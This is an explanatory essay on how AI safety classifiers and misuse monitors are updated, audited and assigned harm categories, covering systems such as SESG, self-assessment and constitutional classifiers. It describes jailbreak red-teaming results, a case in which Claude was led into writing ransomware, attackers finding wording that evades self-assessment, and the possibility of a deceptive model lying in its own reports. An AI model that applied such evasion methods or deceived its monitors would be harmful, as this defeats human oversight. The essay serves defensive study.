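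The experiment did not test the hardest part of running such a system live, which is separating real attacks from false alarms. AdaptiveGuard's precision of 96.8% implies that it marked about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%, as unusual. These false alarms mattered little in a test where more than half the prompts were attacks. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations with 1,000 harmful ones, the same rate would produce about 350,000 false alarms. Yang and colleagues updated the classifier only on attacks that the detector had correctly identified, so it was never trained on false alarms. On a live service, someone would have to remove them before updating the classifier.

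The harmless test prompts were also all short questions in everyday language, so the test can't show whether a classifier has learned to recognise an attack or just to flag anything unusual. A classifier that flags anything unusual would wrongly flag harmless prompts that contain computer code or are written in a rare language.

### SESG: a full update in live use

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), a system that retrains a classifier with much less human work. Sangfor, a Chinese cybersecurity company, built it and has used it since April 2026 as the main way to update the guardrail it sells. Two of the paper's authors work at Sangfor, and a third did the research there as an intern. They have published their test sets, so outsiders can run other guardrails on them, but nobody outside the company has confirmed the figures from live use.

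The guardrail is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. SESG carries out the whole process, except that people confirm each new threat before an update starts and take over if the update fails.

#### Finding a new category

Sangfor relies on its security staff to collect new disguises from customers' reports, internal attack exercises, research papers and forums, because disguises vary too much for the team to trust automatic detection. It also learns of new categories of harm mainly from customers. SESG gives each conversation a novelty score to find categories that nobody has reported.

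An embedding model first turns the conversation *x* into a list of numbers, φ(x). SESG then finds the *k* = 10 most similar examples in the classifier's training data and averages their distances from it:

s(x) = (1/k) · Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

Two texts have a cosine of 1 when their embeddings point in the same direction, which means the embedding model represents them as nearly the same in meaning. A conversation gets a score of 0.1 if its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours is 0.9, and a score of 0.5 if the average is 0.5. LADE uses a similar average to block texts close to known attacks, while SESG looks for texts that are far from everything in the training data.

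SESG scores each training example against all the others and sets the threshold at the value that 99% of the scores fall below. It recalculates the threshold after every update, so that a category the classifier has learned no longer looks new.

A high score shows only that a text is unfamiliar. Even if live traffic matched the training data, 1% of it would exceed the threshold, or 100,000 of every 10 million conversations. A customer's new product or a big news story could add thousands more. SESG therefore groups similar high-scoring conversations and reports only groups with at least 30 members. Sangfor's staff then decide whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people talk about, or noise.

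The minimum of 30 saves the staff a lot of work, but it also means one careful person who misuses the service a few times will never show up. The paper doesn't report how many groups turned out to be harmful, so it is hard to judge how much the novelty score adds to what customers already report.

#### Writing harmful and harmless examples

One new category was help with gambling. A bank, for instance, might report that the guardrail was letting such requests through. For each new category, Sangfor's staff write a description and attach at least 30 examples. For gambling, they explain the difference between helping people gamble and merely discussing it. Three language models from different companies then generate roughly 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. In most rounds, half are in Chinese and half in English.

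This is proliferation with matching harmless examples added to the attacks. In the gambling round, all the harmless examples were about gambling or a closely related topic. One harmful example is a question about which staking system for a dice game is more scientific, and one harmless example is a question about how banks can spot illegal flows of money. If the harmless half had been about cooking, the classifier could have scored well by blocking every mention of betting.

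SESG uses a language model to derive rules for a new disguise from the staff's examples and apply them to plain requests from a pool of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless texts. Both kinds then appear in the new disguise, so the classifier can't use the disguise alone as a sign of harm, a check that AdaptiveGuard's experiment lacked.

Before training, a language model checks that each example has the right label. Just asking the model whether a text is harmful works badly here, because a betting guide and a warning against betting share most of their words. SESG therefore turns the staff's description into specific rules for the model, such as one that exempts academic work on probability unless it gives practical betting advice. Examples that fail the check go back for rewriting.

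#### Choosing examples by the current classifier's mistakes

On a new category, a classifier usually makes mostly one kind of error. It may let nearly everything through or block nearly everything. A training set split evenly between content to block and content to allow would then include many cases that the classifier already handles well.

SESG finds the useful cases by running the current classifier on each example eight times, with some randomness. An example counts as hard if the classifier gets it wrong even once, or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. SESG keeps all the hard examples and adds half as many easy ones for the label that the classifier handles better, and a quarter as many for the other label.

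In the gambling round, 2,080 of the 4,000 examples were hard. The paper's totals imply that about 1,520 of these were harmful and 560 harmless, which fits a classifier that tended to let gambling requests through. SESG would then have added about 380 easy harmful examples, a quarter of the number of hard harmful ones, and 280 easy harmless examples, half the number of hard harmless ones, for a training set of 2,740. The higher proportion for harmless examples stops the set from tilting further towards harmful ones.

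#### Deploying, repairing or starting again

SESG next trains a fresh classifier on the examples it has kept from all rounds so far. It tests that classifier on the new scenario and every earlier one, then uses the F1 scores to choose the next step.

| Test result | Next step |
|---|---|
| Below 90 on the new scenario | Generate the training examples again |
| At least 95 on the new scenario, and no earlier scenario down by more than 5 points | Deploy |
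| Anything else | Repair the classifier and test it again |

The repair uses reinforcement learning. The classifier labels the accumulated examples several times and receives a reward for correct answers, with a heavier penalty for missing harm than for a false alarm. Two of the six rounds that the paper describes in detail needed this step. It raised their scores from 92.65 to 96.65 and from 93.46 to 98.44, enough to deploy both.

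The team chose the limits of 90, 95 and 5 itself. An F1 score counts a missed threat and a wrongly blocked customer about equally, so two classifiers can both score 95 and still differ a lot in how often they make each mistake.

#### Results of the gambling round

The gambling classifier passed on the first attempt. Sangfor tested it on 357 harmful and 399 harmless texts, and tried other ways of choosing the training data.

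| Training data for the new category | Examples | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 0 | 42.58% | 17.79% | 52.42 |
| All examples | 4,000 | 96.92% | 2.01% | 97.32 |
| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 89.92% | 8.77% | 90.06 |
| Hard examples, with the shares of easy ones swapped | 2,980 | 96.64% | 8.02% | 94.00 |
| SESG's choice | 2,740 | 98.88% | 1.50% | 98.61 |

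The original classifier caught 152 of the 357 harmful texts and wrongly flagged 71 of the 399 harmless ones. The updated classifier caught 353 and wrongly flagged 6. Changing the threshold alone could not have improved both figures.

A little of the gain came before this round. The starting figures are for the version that Sangfor had in production at the end of March, and updates for three other threats had already raised its F1 score on gambling from 52.42 to 59.97. The test texts are largely harmful requests that the live classifier had missed and harmless ones that it had wrongly flagged, plus some difficult harmless cases that staff wrote, so a false positive rate of 1.50% on them doesn't mean that the classifier would block 1.50% of a bank's customers.

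Choosing examples carefully made less difference than the table might suggest. The classifier trained on the smaller set caught seven more harmful texts and flagged two fewer harmless ones than the classifier trained on all 4,000 examples. In another round, on role-play attacks, the full set did very slightly better. The smaller set mainly reduces computation, and the reduction grows with each round because SESG retrains on all the retained examples every time.

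In that role-play round, the original classifier caught 97.38% of the harmful texts but also flagged 66.87% of the harmless ones. Retraining cut the false positive rate to 1.71% and left the true positive rate almost unchanged. A system that searches for misses can therefore also reduce overblocking, if someone supplies harmless examples in the same style.

#### Two months in production

Between April and June 2026, Sangfor had to teach its guardrail 15 new threats, and SESG handled 14 of them. The exception was an attack in a language for which little training text exists. The models that write SESG's examples are weak in that language, so the training data were poor, and after two failed attempts Sangfor's staff took over. An attacker who is looking for a lasting gap might do best in just such a language. (SESG also handles only single requests and single exchanges so far, so an attack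 spread over a long conversation is beyond it.)

A typical update took 16 hours: 2 for staff to confirm the threat and prepare the examples, 5 to generate data, 3 to check and select the data, and 6 to train. A repair added 8 hours. When the company's staff had labelled the data by hand, each threat had taken them 40 to 90 hours, and they could handle three or four a month.

The time saving looks real, but it is measured only from when staff take up a threat. It excludes the days or weeks before 30 similar conversations build up or a customer complains, as well as the review before release. According to the paper, the pace of updates now depends on how fast threats come to light and pass that review, and no longer on engineering work.

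#### Why AdaptiveGuard scored 18.80

The Sangfor team also ran AdaptiveGuard on their six new threats. It did fairly well on the three disguises, but scored only 18.80 on false claims about which country a place belongs to. One test text is a question about hot pot restaurants, worded as if the Chinese city of Chongqing were in South Korea. Because nothing about this wording is odd, AdaptiveGuard's detector never triggered an update, and the classifier never learned the category.

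The score mostly reflects this missing update. Sangfor's categories follow the content rules of the countries where its customers operate, and a classifier can't apply such a rule until someone supplies it. None of the eight static guardrails in the comparison scored above 27.05 on these texts. Sangfor's own guardrail scored 21.56 before its update and 98.98 afterwards.

AdaptiveGuard can sometimes detect a new harm even when the wording is ordinary. Its detector responded to the gambling texts, and AdaptiveGuard scored 86.35 on them after the team trained it on all the data SESG had generated. But an operator can't tell in advance which new harms will look unusual enough to trigger the detector, and gets no warning when it misses one.

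### Self-assessment: asking the main model

A capable language model already knows a lot about fraud, malware and abuse, so it may recognise misuse that nobody trained a classifier to find. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2026) describes a way to use this knowledge. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short hidden instruction that asks Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

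In self-assessment, the main model does the judging, so it isn't a safety classifier in the strict sense. Because Claude has just processed the conversation and still holds the results in memory, it only has to read one more instruction and write a few words. The extra computing comes to less than 2%, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method.

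#### How much it finds

Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5's self-assessments with the verdicts of a stronger model given detailed instructions. At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger model labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it labeled high priority. These rates measure agreement with the stronger model, so if that model misses some kind of misuse, self-assessment can miss it too without affecting the rates.

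凤凰网 reports two further Anthropic experiments relevant to new kinds of harm. The first compared four models of different sizes. At the same false positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. The second left all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the training data for self-assessment. Detection in the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. The model could therefore detect a harm expressed in ordinary words that its training for the task had not covered, which AdaptiveGuard's detector failed to do. Fraud is an easy case, though, because any large language model is trained on plenty of text about it, and a rule that only one country or customer applies would be a harder test.

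In the example of 10 million conversations, a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 100,000 false alarms. Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious flags to its safety staff. If errors were independent, a harmless account with 20 conversations a day would collect three or more flags on only about one day in 1,000. In practice they are not independent, because a security researcher may ask borderline questions all day. Anthropic can reduce this problem by noting in the hidden instruction which research it has authorised.

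Anthropic began using the method in June. It has since uncovered a group that was automating investment scams and more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. Anthropic reported the child abuse violations to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Zhang and colleagues say that other methods had missed some of this large-scale misuse, and that the findings have helped them improve their other classifiers. Self-assessment can therefore supply the confirmed failures that a retraining system needs to start.

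#### Can a model judge itself?

O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the method gives up an important protection. A separate classifier may understand less than Claude does, but it has not already been fooled by the jailbreak that persuaded Claude to cooperate. In self-assessment, the same model judges the exchange with the same persuasive text still in its context, so the jailbreak may fool it again.

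There is some reason to think it often won't. Models sometimes answer requests that they would classify as harmful if asked. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a forum post about tests of monitoring systems, calls this a lack of "metacognitive coherence". 凤凰网's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic that fits the pattern. A user who claimed to be preparing a security exercise led Claude step by step into writing ransomware. Claude then gave the conversation the highest priority, 10, and recorded that it had not refused.

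Self-assessment works less well against attackers who can see the verdict. When Anthropic tried it as a live block, it cut the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could notice what triggered it and try something else. This is the best evidence for O'Shei's objection, because it means a determined person can find wording that gets both a harmful answer and a mild assessment. Anthropic keeps the verdicts hidden and uses them only for later review, so attackers get no feedback, but the harmful answer has already gone out by then.

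Claude learned to write the assessments from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it can miss the same problems that model misses. A future model that deceived its users on purpose could also lie in its report. O'Shei expects companies to keep independent checks alongside self-assessment, and the results support doing so.

### What a company can't learn from blocked requests

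All these systems learn from conversations, and the classifier partly determines which conversations take place. The company therefore learns mostly from the requests the classifier lets through, because it can look at the answer, the user's next messages and perhaps a report of harm. A blocked request has no answer or consequences to examine. A reviewer can still read the request, but the wording alone often doesn't show whether the person was a student or a criminal. A wrongly blocked user may complain, but many will just rephrase or leave.

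Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) gave this problem its standard form in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. A learner sees one item at a time, accepts or rejects it, and learns the right answer only if it accepts. Someone sorting apples by their looks is in the same position, because they can only check an apple by biting into it. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) points out that tasting has a cost, because nobody can sell the apple afterwards, and applies the model to spam filters and network monitoring.

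In the formal version, the learner sees an item x_t in each round *t*, predicts 0 or 1, and learns the true label only if it predicts 1. For a classifier that learns from the consequences of its decisions, predicting 1 means letting the request through. *Apple Tasting* (2023) calls a problem learnable if the number of mistakes the learner is expected to make beyond those of the best available rule grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*.

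The missing labels can make learning much slower. Suppose one of the rules the learner is considering is always right. A learner that sees every label then either makes a limited number of mistakes, however long it runs, or keeps making them at a steady rate. With apple-tasting feedback, the number of mistakes can also grow in proportion to √T, where T is the number of requests. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 1,000 mistakes after a million requests and 2,000 after four million, so mistakes continue but make up a shrinking share of decisions. A safety classifier can't rely on even this slowdown, because attacks and policies change and no fixed rule stays right.

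#### Why wrongful blocks tend to last

Wrongly blocking a type of request is harder to correct than wrongly allowing one. For example, an operator might let through the first ten requests of each type, then block the type once at least a fifth of those seen so far were harmful. If the true share is 5%, there is about a 1 in 12 chance that two or more of the first ten will be harmful. The operator then blocks the type and, if it learns only from requests that get through, never sees the evidence that the block was a mistake. If the first ten requests of a dangerous type happened to be harmless, later ones would soon correct the error. Over many types of request, such a system becomes stricter than it needs to be.

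When a company learns only from its review queue, its staff read only the conversations that the classifier flagged. They find false alarms but not the harmful conversations that the classifier missed.

One-sided feedback also distorts tests. Lakkaraju and colleagues described this in 2017 as the selective labels problem. For instance, courts can observe whether defendants commit another offence before trial only if a judge releases them, so the records provide little evidence of what the people in jail would have done. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, makes the more general point that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions of the system it is meant to improve on.

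A stricter replacement for a safety classifier is easier to test than a more lenient one. If the new version would block some conversations that the old one allowed, the company can look at how those conversations went. It can't do this for requests that the new version would allow but the old one blocked, because those conversations never took place.

### What random audits can repair

The usual remedy is to check a few of the items that the learner would have passed over, which gives it evidence about decisions that would otherwise go unchecked. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) does this with STAP, an algorithm that Helmbold and colleagues developed. STAP picks the extra items at random.

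For serious categories such as weapons, a company can have experts read a sample of blocked requests, or let the main model write the answer and show it only to a reviewer, because sending users answers to a random sample would be too dangerous. For milder categories, it might let a small share of requests through. Reading a request gives weaker evidence than seeing what the user did next, but it is enough to catch obvious mistakes.

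*Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that when some rule is always right, a learner that makes no random choices can succeed wherever a randomised one can. Random audits are still useful in practice because they allow an unbiased estimate of the error rate. If each item has a known chance *p* of being audited, each error the auditors find represents about 1/*p* errors in the whole traffic. Random audits also prevent attackers from predicting which conversations the auditors will read.

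Audits of blocked requests reveal a lot for little effort. In the base-rate example with a false positive rate of 0.05%, a random sample of 100 flagged conversations would contain about 84 mistakes, enough to show what the classifier is getting wrong. For the operator that blocked a type of request after seeing ten examples that happened to be unrepresentative, a sample of 100 would contain about five harmful requests. That 5% rate is far below the 20% that justified the block.

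Audits of allowed conversations yield much less. The classifier in the example misses 50 harmful conversations among the almost 10 million it allows, or about one in 200,000. Reviewers who read 10,000 at random would most likely find none.

The company can do better by auditing a larger share of the allowed conversations with high scores than of the rest. Suppose 40 of the 50 misses are among the 20,000 allowed conversations with the highest scores. Auditing one in ten of these takes 2,000 reviews and finds about four misses, which gives a correct estimate of 40 in total. The other ten misses are scattered among conversations that the classifier scored as clearly harmless. Auditing one in 10,000 of those takes another 1,000 reviews and will almost certainly find none of the ten.

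New disguises and new categories are likely to be among those last ten, because the classifier gives them low scores. To find them without reading too much traffic, reviewers need a second way of ranking it that doesn't depend on the classifier's score. A novelty score and self-assessment can each do this, and a company that runs both can send its auditors to the conversations where their results differ from the classifier's.

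## Changing the categories themselves

When auditors find a harmful conversation that the classifier allowed, the operator has to work out why. The classifier may have misapplied one of its categories, which more training examples can often fix. Or the conversation may not fit any category, in which case someone has to decide whether the categories should cover it.

### A better boundary or a different category

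An operator can tell these two kinds of change apart by having people label the same texts before and after an update. If the correct labels stay the same and the classifier gets more of them right, the update improved the boundary of an existing category. If some of the correct labels change, the operator has changed the categories themselves, perhaps by redefining one to exempt news reports, splitting one so that each part can be treated differently, or adding one for texts that nobody used to call harmful. Some of the old test labels are then wrong, so a classifier that scores worse on them may be applying the new categories correctly.

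A classifier can get better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones and still fail to cover whole kinds of harm. *Reflect-Guard* (Lin, You and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama Guard 3 on 1,000 examples to write a short analysis of each prompt before giving its verdict. The trained model caught 92.1% of disguised harmful prompts, up from 51.3%, but it also wrongly flagged 142 of 945 harmless prompts, about 100 more than before. It still missed 103 harmful prompts in the full test, including 32 about private information and 26 about stereotypes and discrimination. Every version of the model missed an undisguised prompt about how to see whom a partner is texting.

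Lin and colleagues attribute such misses to a shortage of training examples for those harms, but elsewhere they suggest that the prompts pass for genuine research questions, so the cause isn't settled. The test did have a name for each of these harms, so a category can be on the list and still be largely missing from what the classifier has learned.

### Rewriting the rules and retraining

Anthropic's method for changing categories starts with the constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a constitution that lists both harmless and harmful content. For chemical weapons, the harmless content includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and the harmful content includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

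A language model without safety training then writes requests that cover the whole list, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any refusals. The team makes more versions of these texts by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques, so that the same content appears in many forms under the same label. It also has a model invent new jailbreaks from descriptions of known ones. The training data also includes harmless texts from outside contractors, which help keep the classifier from blocking ordinary requests.

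Because the rules reach the classifier only through these examples, it also learns any misreading by the model that writes them.

The output classifier has to judge an answer while the main model is still writing it. During training, the team compares its score at every token with the label of the complete answer. If *s* is the classifier's own score at each token, the score that counts at token *n* is:

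p_n = (1 − ω) · s_n + ω · max(s_1, …, s_n)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, gradually shifting training from the separate scores to the maximum. The maximum matches how the classifier works in use, because the system can't take back a decision to stop an answer. The team doesn't start with the maximum because it lets the classifier learn from only one token at a time, which can make training unstable.

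#### What the paid testers attacked

Anthropic invited 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 were active and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They had to get answers to ten dangerous questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an automatic grader found at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

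None of the 113 reports covered all ten questions. Nine covered more than six at the half-detail standard, but none covered more than five when the graders required full detail. Many of the better results exploited the grading. For instance, very long answers could earn points by mentioning enough of the expected terms. One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak because a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

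This is good evidence that a classifier built from written rules can resist determined people. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it. The 4.4% jailbreak success rate and the 0.38% refusal figure both come from a later classifier with a different constitution, which covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested that classifier on a prepared set of attacks, not with the paid testers.

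With the original, wider constitution, the improved method produced a version that refused about 1.74% of traffic. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the 0.38%, which is an increase over the unguarded model's refusals. Still, the list of categories probably accounts for part of the difference. A company that adds categories should expect to block more harmless requests even if its training method stays the same.

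Replacing the whole constitution showed that the method works for more than one set of rules. It is weaker evidence that the method can handle a more common task, adding one category to a live classifier without disturbing the others. Anthropic's 2026 biology update, which took several weeks, is closer to that task.

### Classifiers that read the policy

The second route avoids retraining. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Each takes a written policy and a text to classify, and reasons about the policy before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary trained classifier, which infers the policy from thousands of labelled examples. A gaming forum could write a policy against posts about cheating and start using it the same day.

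OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained that model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching human experts' judgements on how a policy applies. When OpenAI launches a new product, it often starts with a strict policy and edits the text as it learns which risks are real. In some launches, this kind of reasoning took up to 16% of all the computing power used. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small classifiers first and passes on only the texts relevant to those subjects, much as Anthropic's probe escalates suspicious exchanges.

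#### How accurate it is

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test that gave models several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model reached the right verdict under all of them. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was right on 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. With five policies and independent errors, a model that is right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%.

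Comparisons with trained classifiers are harder to find. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better, but gives no figure. On a moderation test set that OpenAI published in 2022, gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 score of 82.9. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* reports results for eight trained guardrails on the same set, and the best of them, Llama Guard 3, scored 80.3. OpenAI gave its model the company's own policies, while the eight guardrails used their makers' prompts and categories. Part of gpt-oss-safeguard's small lead may therefore come from having been given the right policy, and the ability to use a supplied policy is the design's main attraction.

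An older comparison instead favored trained classifiers. Sharma and colleagues tested theirs against a larger Claude model that was only prompted to classify, and the trained classifiers blocked more attacks, caused fewer refusals and cost less to run. But that was before companies trained reasoning models specially for this task, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

#### Where reading fails

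*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) is a harder test. It has 3,000 policies written for 1,000 conversations, and models must name every rule that a conversation breaks. At the first level, each policy has about 16 rules that a model can check one by one. The second level adds exceptions, which can excuse a breach, and conditions, which can turn an acceptable answer into a breach. The third level restates everything in an invented framework, so a model has to learn the framework's concepts from the policy text.

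| Share of conversations with every broken rule correctly named | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger model | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| The same model, given one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Each conversation broke about six rules on average, and a single mistake was enough to fail it. An operator who only needs to decide whether to block doesn't need that level of accuracy. But the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% should seriously concern anyone who wants to change a category by adding an exception, because real policies contain many exceptions.

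The last row suggests a remedy, because the model handled exceptions far better when the researchers picked out one rule at a time and supplied the other rules that bore on it. Its trouble therefore lay more in combining the rules of a long policy than in understanding each one. But a second-level policy had about 29 rules, so checking them separately takes about 29 runs per conversation, and somebody has to work out beforehand which rules depend on one another.

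Models also made more basic errors. They matched a keyword and missed that the chatbot was quoting or denying a claim, or they applied an exception because one phrase resembled its wording.

Training can also tie a classifier to the policy it learned from. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), image classifiers trained at the most extreme of five policy levels did much worse at the others. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) measures this directly by keeping the image fixed, switching to a policy that requires a different verdict, and checking whether the classifier's verdict changes. Training on more policies helps, but perhaps only with policies similar to those added. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policies raised a small classifier's score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a benchmark that those policies came from, but barely changed its scores on two others.

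Classifiers that read a written policy already handle simple categories well enough that adding a new one is a matter of publishing a document. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI released policy texts for six kinds of content, including harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges and romantic or violent roleplay. Developers can use these texts with gpt-oss-safeguard unchanged or rewrite them. Much of the work is then in writing the policy, and OpenAI says even experienced teams struggle to turn a general aim into precise rules.

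### Finding categories in traffic

Before people can add a category by rewriting the constitution or editing a policy, they have to know which one is missing. Live traffic can help them find out, though its first well-known use was to refine the boundaries of existing categories. In 2022, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI described a moderation system that used active learning, in which the current model helps choose which texts from live traffic people should label next. This finds more examples of rare harms than random sampling does. The labellers sorted the texts into categories that OpenAI had already defined.

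Clustering can suggest something that isn't on the list of categories. In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool for doing this. Claude summarises each conversation, software groups the summaries by meaning, and Claude writes a title for each group. Analysts can then see what people use the service for without reading individual conversations. Clio led Anthropic to a network of accounts that were producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the overall pattern did. Although the cluster was new, it fit an existing category because Anthropic already prohibited coordinated abuse of this kind.

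Sangfor uses confirmed clusters to start retraining, but it still hears of new categories mainly from customers. This may be because the clustering software groups texts by subject. Requests for gambling help share a subject, so they should form a visible group. But false claims about which country a city belongs to can appear in questions about food, museums or travel, and the software will probably group each one with ordinary questions on the same subject.

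Clusters also rarely separate harmful texts from harmless ones. A gambling cluster could contain betting systems, probability homework and advice on how to stop gambling. Sangfor's distinction between helping people gamble and discussing gambling would split that cluster, and the distances between the texts would not show where to split it.

### Four tiers of cyber use

Anthropic's published categories for Claude Fable 5 show in unusual detail how a company draws such lines. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four tiers.

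| Tier | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of physical systems, removal of stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can restrict access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
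| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing how malware works, training courses | Allow; any blocks are mistakes or part of the safety margin |

Fraud without a hacking element, cheating in games and bypassing captchas are outside all four tiers. Separate classifiers block some of these activities, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful.

Technically similar tasks can fall into different tiers. Analysing malware is classed as benign and debugging it as prohibited, although both can involve the same code. Some prohibited techniques are part of defenders' regular work, but Anthropic bans them, at least for now, because it judges that attackers gain far more from the help than defenders do.

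The second tier depends on facts that a request doesn't contain. A penetration test and a break-in can produce the same messages, but only the penetration test has the system owner's consent. Better checks on users' identities could therefore let Anthropic allow much of this tier without further training the classifier on the texts.

The line between the second and third tiers also moves without anyone editing a rule. Finding a software flaw is high-risk if no other widely available model can find it and low-risk if many can, so some requests change tier when a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks follows the same logic. It gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software. This would have been a serious jailbreak in December 2021, when no tool could find the flaw. Every scanner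 now detects it, so the same output no longer helps an attacker. A classifier trained only on conversations cannot track such changes.

### Who decides what counts as harmful

These cases support the argument that a system can't learn its categories from data alone. Clustering traffic shows which conversations are similar, and a novelty score shows which groups are unlike the training data. But a new group may be people asking about a new phone or people asking for help with a new kind of fraud. Calling the second group harmful requires a standard that someone has to supply, because the clusters don't contain one.

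One objection is that the data include people's judgments about what is acceptable as well as raw conversations. Staff label texts, customers complain about what got through, and users appeal against blocks. A system that learns from these judgments also learns norms, without anyone having to write the category down. Safety Reasoner's training partly fits this description, because the model was rewarded for agreeing with human experts.

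The reply is that labels reflect the norms of whoever gives them. A bank reports a failure when the classifier allows gambling advice, but a betting company would report one when it blocks that advice. Appeals come from people whose requests the classifier blocked. Someone harmed by content it allowed may never have used the service, and so has no decision to appeal. OpenAI consulted outside organisations on its policies for teenagers, and one of them, everyone.ai, later wrote its own policy on exclusivity and overreliance. These risks aren't among OpenAI's six headings, and collecting more labels under those headings would not have added them.

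I think the reply is right about where categories come from, but it applies less often than it might seem to.

Many new categories are special cases of an existing rule. Each of Sangfor's three new categories fell under one of ten headings the company already used, just as the spam network found with Clio fell under an existing ban. Labels and examples can supply most of the detail under an existing heading, but they can't show whether the heading belongs on the list.

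Test scores don't show this either, because they measure agreement with labels someone has already settled. Zhang, He and colleagues removed conversations from their benchmark when human reviewers disputed the label or found the rule ambiguous. This makes sense for testing whether a model can follow a rule, but it excludes the cases where people disagree about the rule.

#### Territorial-sovereignty misinformation

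One of Sangfor's three new categories is "territorial-sovereignty misinformation", meaning false claims about which country a place belongs to. The updated guardrail learned it almost perfectly and still scored 99.12 on it after four further updates. A high score cannot justify a category, however, so this one remains open to dispute.

The score measures agreement with Sangfor, because the company's security staff decided what counts as harmful and the 2,034 harmful and 1,795 harmless test texts follow their decisions. The company's ten categories follow local content rules. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* lists violations of territorial sovereignty under the category of endangering national security, and other categories cover subversion of state power and damage to the country's reputation.

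No one disputes that the published example, which places Chongqing in South Korea, is false, but deciding whether such a statement is harmful enough to block is already a political choice. The category becomes more contentious when ownership of a territory is disputed. India and Pakistan, for example, both claim Kashmir. A company in each country could write a definition, generate 4,000 examples and train a classifier that scores 99 on its own test, and the two classifiers would label the same sentence in opposite ways.

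Sangfor's guardrail learned another category, dangerous safety advice, equally well, with an F1 score of 99.22 after the final update. One example recommends switching on an extractor fan during a gas leak, which could ignite the gas. Hardly anyone would object to blocking that advice, so the scores don't show which category is controversial.

A classifier that reads its policy makes the disagreement easier to see and act on, though the disagreement remains. *SingGuard* (2026), for example, has a built-in list that includes politically sensitive content, and an operator can narrow the list or replace it with other rules when the classifier runs. When the policy is trained into the classifier, customers depend on what the supplier chooses to publish. Sangfor's researchers published their full definition of gambling assistance but only a short description and a few examples for territorial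 claims, so it is unclear how the guardrail should treat disputed places.

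## Moving the line between blocked and allowed requests

Even when everyone agrees on what a category covers, the operator has to decide how likely harm must be before the classifier blocks a request. Many requests about security or biology could come from a professional or an attacker, and the classifier can only estimate which is more likely. The right threshold depends on how much harm is done by blocking a legitimate request and by allowing a harmful one.

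### What each mistake costs

Suppose a request has a probability *p* of being harmful. C_miss is the cost of answering a harmful request, and C_block is the cost of blocking a harmless one. Allowing the request has an expected cost of p · C_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_block. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_block

which rearranges to

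p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false block | Block when the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 10 times as much | 9.1% |
| 100 times as much | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.1% |
| 10,000 times as much | 0.01% |

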